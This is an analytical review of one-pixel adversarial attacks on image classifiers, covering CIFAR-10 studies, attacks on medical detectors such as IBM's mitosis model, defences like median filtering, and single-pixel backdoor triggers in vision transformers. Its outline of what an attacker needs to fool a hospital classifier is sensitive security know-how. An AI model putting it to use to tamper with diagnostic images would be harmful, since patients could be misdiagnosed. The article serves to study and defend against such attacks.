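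The first version of "One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" argued that a search along the axes can go much further from the image than earlier attacks, which stayed within a small sphere around it. This is true of the change to any single value, but whether it is true of straight-line distance depends on the earlier attack. Kotyan and Vargas ran several standard attacks that may shift every value by up to eight steps. These can move an image a straight-line distance of 443, almost exactly the distance from black to white at one pixel.

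Su and colleagues also drew conclusions about the shape of the region that a network assigns to each class. Some photographs kept their label under every one-pixel attack, and the researchers took this to mean that the class's region extends a long way along each axis. Fewer photographs kept their label when the attack could change three or five pixels, so the researchers inferred that the region is narrow in other directions. They pictured it with many long, thin extensions, like pipes.

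The data support this only weakly. DE may have missed a pixel that works, so a failed attack does not prove that the region extends to the end of every axis. The share of resistant photographs fell from 26% with one pixel to 13% with five, but extra pixels give the attacker more options, so we would expect a fall whatever the region's shape. For example, if the correct class leads by 1.2 logits and each of three pixels can independently reduce the lead by 0.5, changing one pixel fails and changing all three succeeds, even if the boundary is perfectly flat.

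Testing the idea would require measuring the distance from the same photograph to the boundary in many directions, including ones that change several pixels at once. A thin region would have boundaries close in most of these directions and far away along the axes.

A second inference, made by Su and colleagues, is that photographs of the same class share their vulnerable directions, so the boundaries near them probably have similar shapes. They based this on the class pairs, since the attack often changed the label from cat to dog and seldom from cat to automobile. These counts show that certain classes are easy to reach from one another, but they do not establish a shared direction. They record only the two classes and not the position or colour of the pixel, so two cats could both be labelled dogs because of changes to completely different pixels.

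### One large change or many small ones

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples by the nearly linear way in which networks add up their inputs. In a linear model, the lead of the correct class over a wrong one is a weighted sum of the colour values:

lead = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + b

Here x_1 to x_n are the colour values, w_1 to w_n are their weights, and b is a constant. If an attacker shifts each value by a small amount ε in whichever direction reduces the lead, the lead falls by ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|). Each shift is too small to notice, but there are thousands of them, so their combined effect can be large.

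Su and colleagues responded that this assumption "might not be necessary for explaining the weakness", because they had changed only one pixel. They were right in the narrow sense that a label can change without thousands of small effects adding up. But their result doesn't contradict linearity, because a linear model also responds strongly to a large change in an input with a large weight. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, an average successful one-pixel change would reduce the lead as much as a one-step shift in every pixel if the changed pixel's weights were seven to eight times the average and all three channels moved in the damaging direction.

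Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, show that changing very few inputs can be enough to change the label even when all the boundaries are flat. They consider m flat boundaries that divide the input space into regions. Moving a single input far enough takes the image to one particular side of each boundary, depending on the signs of that input's weights. There are 2^m possible combinations of sides, so if the signs are random and there are more than 2^m inputs, some input is likely to have the right combination for a chosen region.

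For 20 boundaries, this takes about a million inputs. If the attacker may change two inputs, about 250 are roughly enough. In the researchers' tests with random boundaries, pairs drawn from 250 inputs covered about 35% of the possible combinations, and coverage rose quickly towards 100% as they added inputs. The 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph would be enough for 11 boundaries under the single-input rule.

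For a deep network with m classes, Shamir and colleagues expect that changing about m inputs is enough to make it output any class. They tested this on MNIST, where different changes to the same 11 pixels could make a network label a digit as any other with high confidence. Their calculations let an input value grow without limit, so they don't apply directly to pictures whose values must stay between 0 and 255. The calculations show why attacks on a few inputs are not surprising in principle, but don't predict how often changing one pixel to a colour in that range will change the label.

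Real networks are also far from linear over such large changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* showed this through the gradient's poor predictions. A linear account therefore probably fits small changes to every pixel better than it fits a large change to one pixel.

### How one pixel's influence spreads through the layers

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, followed the change through a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They ran the network on the original and the altered photograph and compared the maps that each layer produced. At each position in layer i, their propagation map shows the largest difference across the layer's filters:

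PM_i = max over k of |FM_(i,k) − FM_(i,k)^adv|

FM_(i,k) is the map that filter k produces from the original photograph, and the map marked "adv" comes from the altered photograph. A second kind of propagation map uses the average difference instead of the largest. If three filters give 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 at some position before the change and 1.2, 0.6 and 1.0 after it, the differences are 0.8, 0.1 and 0, so the first map shows 0.8 there and the second shows 0.3.

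The 2019 formulas lack the absolute value signs, so increases and decreases would partly cancel in the average. Vargas and Su (2020) added the signs in the workshop version of *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* but kept the same results, so the omission was probably a notation error.

In one successful attack, which made the network label the picture "automobile", the difference started at a small spot and spread until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map at the last layer. The largest differences grew and shrank from layer to layer, while the average stayed about the same and came mostly from certain filters. Vargas and Su found similar patterns in all the successful attacks they looked at.

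A change to one pixel spreads largely because of how a convolutional network is designed. A layer with 3 by 3 filters spreads the change to a 3 by 3 area, and the next such layer spreads it to a 5 by 5 area. After 16 layers the area can be 33 pixels wide, enough to cover a CIFAR-10 photograph. The strength of the change is more informative than its spread, because the network could have weakened it along the way. In the successful attacks, some differences were close to the largest value in the original feature map.

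Failed changes did not all fade, as three examples show:

| Correct label, which the network kept | Influence in the last layer | Confidence in the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Almost none | Not given |
| Horse | At least as strong as in the successful example | Fell from 99% to 52% |
| Airplane | Similarly strong | Fell from 100% to 99% |

The airplane is the most revealing case, because a strong change reached the last layer but hardly affected the answer. Vargas and Su also averaged the maps over 1,000 attacks, 318 successful and 682 failed. The two averages were so similar that they could not tell success from failure by the amount of change. In the 2019 version, they reported one difference, that failed attacks tended to lie farther from the centre of the picture and to spread more evenly, but they left it out of the 2020 version.

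This similarity is less surprising given that even a failed run of DE ends with the best pixel it could find, so the comparison is between two groups of well-chosen changes. Propagation maps also discard information that the network uses to choose a label. They show how much the filters' outputs changed at each position, but not which filters changed or whether their values rose or fell. A large change that raises the logits of "cat" and "dog" equally does not change their order, while a smaller one that raises only "dog" can reverse it if the original lead of "cat" was small enough. This explanation fits the three examples, but Vargas and Su did not test it.

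### Moving the change to another pixel

Vargas and Su then tested how much the position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs on each of two networks. After each success, they applied the same change once at one of the eight adjacent pixels and once at a random position in the original photograph:

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Successful one-pixel attacks | 2,934 (59%) | 1,638 (33%) |
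| Success of the same change at an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Success of the same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The change was seven to ten times as likely to work at an adjacent pixel as at a random one. The samples are too large for chance to explain the difference. The result agrees with Nam and Kil's exhaustive search on MNIST, in which vulnerable pixels were usually next to each other.

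Vargas and Su say that nearby pixels tend to share the same vulnerability, but moving the change to an adjacent pixel failed about two thirds of the time. They also describe success at a random position as almost impossible, which is too strong. If 3.1% to 4.9% of random positions work, the same change would succeed at an average of about 30 to 50 places in a vulnerable photograph, though a few very vulnerable photographs may account for many of these places.

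They conclude that the vulnerable parts of a network are its receptive fields, the patches of the picture that feed into each unit, rather than pixels or neurons. These patches overlap. With filters of 3 by 3 pixels, each pixel away from the edge lies in nine windows. It shares six of them with the pixel beside it and four with a diagonal neighbour. In deeper layers the patches are larger and overlap more.

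Two neighbouring pixels are not equivalent just because they fall in the same window, although Vargas and Su write that the convolution gives the same result for both. A filter that detects vertical edges might have the weights −1, 0 and 1 from left to right. Brightening the pixel under the weight 1 by 100 steps raises the filter's sum by 100, while brightening the pixel two places to the left by the same amount lowers it by 100.

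A better explanation is that the first layer applies the same filter across the whole picture. Moving the change one pixel to the right therefore shifts the pattern of differences in that layer's map one place to the right. Later layers then receive almost the same pattern in almost the same surroundings. At a random position, the pattern has different surroundings, such as sky instead of fur, and may affect the label differently.

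The locality test cannot separate the effect of overlapping windows from that of similar surroundings. Vargas and Su take the nearly equal success rates on two very different networks as further evidence for receptive fields, but the two networks' windows need not overlap to the same extent. One could move the change two or more pixels away and check whether its success rate falls at distances that match the size of the network's filters. Another test could use a network that divides the picture into separate patches, because two adjacent pixels could then belong to different patches.

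### The conflicting saliency hypothesis

A saliency map shows how strongly a class's output responds to small changes at each pixel. Vargas and Su hypothesized that an adversarial change disturbs this map and draws the network's "attention" away from the object. They left open how saliency maps relate to propagation maps.

Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, looked for such disturbances in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They compared pixel attacks with a gradient attack that makes small changes across the whole image. For each attack, they plotted the gradient of the class output at every pixel and made a second map that weights the last convolutional layer's outputs by their influence on a class.

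In the pixel attacks, the wrong class's saliency moved towards the altered pixels, while the correct class's saliency changed little. The gradient attack blurred the saliency around the object. In the pixel attacks, the maps from the last layer sometimes shifted towards the altered pixels and sometimes away from them.

These results are weak evidence for the hypothesis. Kotyan and Vargas show example pictures but don't say how often each pattern occurred or how many pixels their attack changed. If movement towards the pixel and movement away from it both count as support, few results could count against the idea. A saliency map also shows how the output would respond to a further small change, not why the first change altered the label. A stronger test would check whether the maps of successful attacks differ from those of failed ones, a test the propagation maps did not pass.

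### Resistance to one kind of change but not the other

Some networks resist changes to a few pixels much better than small changes everywhere, and others do the reverse. Kotyan and Vargas's robustness tests included attacks that changed either ten pixels freely or every colour value by at most ten steps:

| Network | Success with ten pixels | Success with ten steps everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 57% | 97% |
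| AllConv | 77% | 75% |
| ResNet | 85% | 83% |
| ResNet with adversarial training | 86% | 57% |

CapsNet resisted attacks on several pixels, but small changes across the whole image fooled it in almost every case. Adversarial training helped ResNet only against these whole-image changes. Two attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images. On about 17% of the images, one attack fooled the undefended ResNet and the other did not.

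These measured differences count against any explanation that reduces robustness to a single distance from the boundary. An image can be far from the boundary along the pixel axes but close to it in a direction that changes every pixel slightly. The results do not show which feature of CapsNet or of adversarial training causes the difference.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) fixed the total amount of change and limited how much of it an attack could put into any one colour value. On CIFAR-10, their main limit on the total was 1,020 steps, about two and a half times the average one-pixel change. Under limits of 32 steps or fewer per value, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network.

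Attacks that use gradients therefore seldom need a large change in any one place if they can spread the same total over many values. The study did not test single pixels, so it doesn't show that an equal total spread across the picture could replace a one-pixel change. Still, on the CIFAR-10 networks the unrestricted attacks succeeded on 89% to 97% of correctly labelled images, far more than any one-pixel attack on ordinary networks of similar accuracy. This suggests that putting the whole change into one pixel is inefficient, though the unrestricted attacks also benefited from a larger total change and access to gradients.

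The pattern was less regular on adversarially trained networks. On two transformers trained to resist small changes across the whole image, one attack lost more than 5% of its original success under every limit tested, which fits Kotyan and Vargas's results for adversarial training. But a second attack on the same transformers kept at least 95% of its success with limits of 64 steps on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. Whether an attack needed large local changes therefore depended on its search method as well as on the network.

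## Tests on medical images and the practical threat

In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020), Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues tried the one-pixel attack on IBM's MAX breast cancer detector, an open-source network built on ResNet-50. Pathologists count the dividing cells in a tissue sample because many divisions suggest a fast-growing tumour. The detector checks small tiles cut from a microscope slide for cell division, or mitosis, and scores each tile from 0 (normal) to 1 (mitosis).

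### The attack on IBM's detector

The 64-by-64-pixel tiles came from TUPAC16, a 2016 contest with 500 digitised slides. The researchers attacked only tiles that the detector had scored correctly and clearly, with at least 0.9 for mitosis and at most 0.1 for normal tissue. This avoids the doubt about mislabelled images that affects the main CIFAR-10 experiment.

The attack used differential evolution with a population of 200 candidates and at most 100 generations. Runs that continued past the first population took about 40 generations on average, or 8,000 to 9,000 queries.

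| | Mitosis tiles | Normal tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles attacked | 5,343 | 80,725 |
| Runs that stopped after the first population | 1,594 | 80,520 |
| Remaining runs | 3,749 | 205 |
| Reported successes (score crossed 0.5) | 3,407 | 173 |
| Reported success rate | 91% | 84% |
| Success rate over all tiles | 64% | 0.2% |

The software ends a run when all the candidates have nearly the same score, and some runs ended immediately. Korpihalkola and colleagues call these runs failures but exclude them from their success rates. Morshed and colleagues repeat the 91% success rate in their review without mentioning the excluded runs.

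The 84% also conflicts with the paper's table, which gives a median score of 0.31 after the attack on normal tiles. With that median, fewer than half of the 205 can have ended above 0.5. Perhaps 173 is the number that stayed below 0.5, which would leave 32 successes, or 0.04% of the normal tiles.

In the 3,749 remaining runs on mitosis tiles, the average score fell from 0.96 to 0.20, and 895 tiles ended below 0.05. In the 205 runs on normal tiles, the average rose from 0.05 to 0.36, and the highest score was 0.86. The attack could therefore often make the classifier miss a dividing cell, but could almost never make it detect one in a normal tile.

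Even the corrected 64% success rate is high for images that the detector had classified so confidently. Su and colleagues succeeded 23% to 35% of the time on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs.

The abstract's claim that changing one pixel of a whole slide can reverse the automatic diagnosis goes beyond the experiment, which changed one pixel per tile. A slide contains many tiles, so to make a tumour with many dividing cells look slow-growing, an attacker would have to alter a pixel in one tile after another and would still fail on about a third of them.

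### Yellow pixels at even coordinates

The altered pixels were easy to see against the dark, reddish tissue. Pure yellow was the most common colour on mitosis tiles, with 2,214 cases, and most of the others were close to it. Korpihalkola and colleagues point out that someone could insert the pixel just before the analysis, so a doctor looking at the original slide would never see it.

In *Chromatic and spatial analysis of one-pixel attacks against an image classifier*, Alatalo, Korpihalkola and colleagues (2021) re-examined the results. In 5,334 of the 5,343 runs on mitosis tiles, the best pixel had an even column number and an even row number, although only a quarter of the pixels in a tile do. The researchers first suspected a bug in their code, but now attribute the pattern to layers in the detector that move their filters two positions at a time, so that a weakness at one pixel recurs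 at every second pixel.

If they are right, cutting the tiles one pixel further to the left could make many of the attacks fail, because the yellow pixel would land in an odd column. The researchers did not test this. Either way, an attacker would benefit from knowing exactly how the laboratory's software divides a slide.

They also tested a few hand-picked tiles almost exhaustively, trying 140,608 colours at each of the 4,096 positions, which took about five hours per tile on one graphics processor. On a tile where the attack had worked, the lowest score was 0.27, down from 0.99. On another, with a larger dark spot, the best of 576 million changes lowered the score only from 0.99998 to 0.99979, so there was no easy pixel for DE to find. The researchers suggest that the spot was too big for one pixel to disguise. This is plausible, but so few hand-picked tiles cannot show how often it explains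 a failure.

### A less visible pixel

The same group then tried to hide the change. Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen, in *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, added a penalty for colours that differ from the surrounding tissue. For mitosis tiles, the search minimised

fitness = 0.6 × score + 0.4 × colour difference

The colour difference is the root-mean-square difference, across red, green and blue, between the new pixel and the average of its eight neighbours. It is scaled from 0 to 1.

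Most attacks failed, and the most effective pixels were now brown instead of yellow. Across 1,771 mitosis tiles, the average score fell only from 0.97 to 0.78, and between 10% and 20% of the tiles ended below 0.5. The highest score among the 2,849 normal tiles was 0.43, so none reached 0.5.

The researchers attributed the lower success to the conflict between the two aims, but the penalty alone is too weak to explain it. If the neighbours average red 60, green 30 and blue 80 (a dark purple), a pure yellow pixel has a colour difference of about 0.70. If that pixel lowers the score from 0.96 to 0.14, the fitness still improves from about 0.58 to 0.36. The search should therefore have ranked many of the old yellow pixels above a brown one that did not change the score.

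The search probably never found more conspicuous colours, because the starting colours all lay within 50 steps of the neighbouring pixels' average in each channel and a run lasted at most 20 generations. A longer search might have brought back the higher success rate and the visible pixels. The changes in the example pictures are less glaring, but the researchers did not report a test with pathologists or other viewers.

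### X-rays, retinal scans and skin images

Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, attacked several other kinds of medical image with DE, using 100 candidates and up to 100 generations. They resized the images to 224 by 224 pixels and trained a ResNet50 on each collection. These are their one-pixel results on three greyscale collections:

| Images | Normal image changed to a disease | Diseased image changed to normal |
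|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 64% | 0% |
| Retinal scans, three diseases | 62% | 0%, 0% and 3% |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 and other pneumonia | 21% | 1.5% and 4% |

Here one pixel often produced a false alarm and hardly ever hid a disease, the reverse of the pathology result. For the first collection, part of the reason may be that the network was already biased towards "pneumonia". Before the attack, it identified every real case but also gave that label to 35% of the normal X-rays. The retinal network had no such bias, since it classified all the normal scans correctly, but its results were just as lopsided.

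The success rates above 60% also suggest that large images are vulnerable. These images have as many pixels as the resized ImageNet photographs on which Su and colleagues succeeded 16% of the time.

The attack's success rate on colour images of skin lesions ranged from 4% for ordinary moles to 80% for dermatofibroma, a harmless growth. For melanoma it was 16%, and in 11 of 100 attacks the network relabelled the cancer as a mole. Before any attack, the network recognised only 56% of melanomas, so its ordinary mistakes were a much bigger danger to patients than the altered pixel.

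The result was more worrying for a fifth collection, made up of chest X-rays that can each show several of 14 diseases. The program calls an X-ray normal if every disease scores below 50%. Changing one pixel made it call 156 of 400 diseased X-rays normal. But Tsai and colleagues had left all normal X-rays out of the training, and this is the only collection for which they give no accuracy figures. Many of the scores may have been barely above 50% before the attack.

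The researchers also interviewed a chest doctor, who thought that one altered image would seldom change a treatment because doctors look at several images of a patient, read the medical records and order further tests. In the doctor's view, only a false "normal" result could do real harm, because a false alarm leads to another examination. This reasoning assumes that a doctor looks at every case, so it is weaker if a hospital uses the program to decide which images a doctor sees.

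### What an attacker needs

All these researchers edited image files and passed them straight to the classifier. An attacker outside the laboratory would need the same conditions:

- **The exact digital input.** The attacker has to alter the file after the camera or scanner has produced it, and must know how the software will crop it.
- **Output probabilities.** DE cannot work from labels alone.
- **Thousands of queries for each image.** The pixel that works on one tile may do nothing on the next.
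- **No later processing.** Resizing can remove or weaken the pixel. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and a lone extreme pixel consists largely of fine detail.

The query requirement is easier to meet when the classifier is public. Anyone can download IBM's detector, search for an effective pixel change on a private copy, and then submit a single altered file to the hospital. Korpihalkola and colleagues ran their queries against a copy on their own system.

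Access to the file is the harder condition to meet. Someone who can rewrite a hospital's images could often replace a whole image with another patient's, or change the stored result, without searching for a pixel. A one-pixel change has the advantage that a person may overlook it. A checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, would still expose the change if the scanner's software had stored the code before the attack.

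### How a median filter removes the pixel

A three-by-three median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels in the square around it. Suppose a grey image contains these values, with the attacker's white pixel in the centre:

52, 55, 51  
54, 255, 53  
50, 56, 52

In order, the nine values are 50, 51, 52, 52, 53, 54, 55, 56 and 255. The middle value is 53, so the filter replaces 255 with 53. If the centre had originally been 52, the filtered value without the attack would have been 52, so the attack changes the filtered pixel by only one step. An averaging filter would do worse, because the average of the nine values is about 75 and the white pixel would leave a pale smudge.

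The altered pixel also belongs to the squares around its eight neighbours, where it can move the middle value by at most one place in the sorted order. An attacker would generally need to control five of the nine pixels in a square to push an extreme value through the filter. On a colour image, the filter can treat red, green and blue separately.

The attacker can respond by running DE on the filter and the network together, since the search needs only the final probabilities. Changing one pixel then has little effect in smooth areas, where neighbouring values are close. It can have a larger effect at a sharp edge, where shifting the filter's output by one place in the sorted order of neighbouring values can change it a lot. The filter also erases real details one pixel wide, which in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels could include an animal's eye.

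### Detection and the original authors' reply

Software can also detect an attack by classifying the image before and after smoothing and raising an alarm if the label changes. Su and colleagues cite two such methods and concede that they do not expect their attack to resist them much better than other few-pixel attacks do.

They answer that such checks take time, because the system must process and classify the image again. The delay could matter for a self-driving car or a security camera that handles many frames a second, but it matters much less for a tissue slide. A system that filters every image also needs only one classification. They add that nobody fully understands how the extra processing affects accuracy, which is a fair reason to test a filter before relying on it.

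Their other, stronger reply is that even if a filter catches the pixel, the network behind it still gives two nearly identical pictures different labels. The filter blocks this attack but doesn't correct the fault, and a different kind of small change may get past the filter.

Aukeala trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, to recognise unusual pathology images. It could detect changes to only a few pixels, but it generalised poorly, and a laboratory would have to retrain it if new equipment or software significantly altered the quality or colours of the images.

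### Dead pixels and other accidents

A faulty sensor can also put a wrong colour in one place. Korpihalkola and colleagues warn of transmission errors, and Tsai and colleagues of malfunctioning instruments, but neither group measured how often such faults change a label. Both groups counted an image as vulnerable if the best of thousands of chosen pixels worked, so their success rates do not measure the effect of a dead pixel, which is a single change in a place and colour that nobody selected. The random search by Su and colleagues has the same limitation, since it kept the best of at least 100 tries per photograph.

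The pathology experiment offers some indirect evidence about stray pixels. Each run began by trying 200 one-pixel changes, spread evenly over positions and colours. On the 80,520 normal tiles where the search stopped at that point, the search had shifted the score by an average of only 0.001. A stray pixel would therefore almost never make this detector mistake normal tissue for a dividing cell. The risk is less clear for mitosis tiles. The first 200 changes also had little effect on 30% of them, but in one published example they had already lowered the score to almost 0.5.

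For CIFAR-10, Vargas and Su's test of moved pixels allows a rough estimate of how often changing a random pixel would fool a network. The estimate is the share of photographs that were vulnerable multiplied by the share of successful changes that still worked at a random position. If no single-pixel change would have worked on the other photographs, the chance for an average photograph is about 1% on ResNet and 3% on LeNet. These figures may be too high for an accidental fault, because DE had chosen the colours to fool the network.

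Most cameras take much larger pictures than these. Shrinking a 12-megapixel photograph to 224 by 224 pixels by averaging combines about 240 original pixels into each new one, so an error of 255 steps shrinks to about one. Tiles cut from a slide at full resolution are not averaged, so the error stays the same size. A dead sensor pixel also recurs across images, so even a small chance of misclassifying each one could add up. A simple test would be to put the same random fault into thousands of correctly labelled images, repeat this with many other faults, and count the changed labels.

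### Pixels planted in training images

A few papers use a single pixel differently, to plant a backdoor. The attacker adds a small mark, called the trigger, to some training images and gives those images a label of the attacker's choice. The network learns to associate the trigger with that label. It then classifies clean images normally but gives the chosen label whenever the trigger appears.

*One Pixel is All I Need* applies this to vision transformers, which the study found more sensitive to changes at the centre of an image patch than at its edges. Its trigger is the contrast between one pixel and the rest of its patch. After one round of training with a very small share of poisoned images, changing one pixel made the model assign the attacker's label to every ImageNet validation image. For many images, changing just one of the 150,528 colour values was enough.

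The two techniques need different kinds of access. A backdoor attacker has to tamper with the training data, but can then use the trigger on almost any image. Su and colleagues left the network unchanged and had to search for a new pixel in every photograph. The backdoor's perfect success rate comes from the poisoned training, so it does not show that one pixel can fool a vision transformer trained on clean images.
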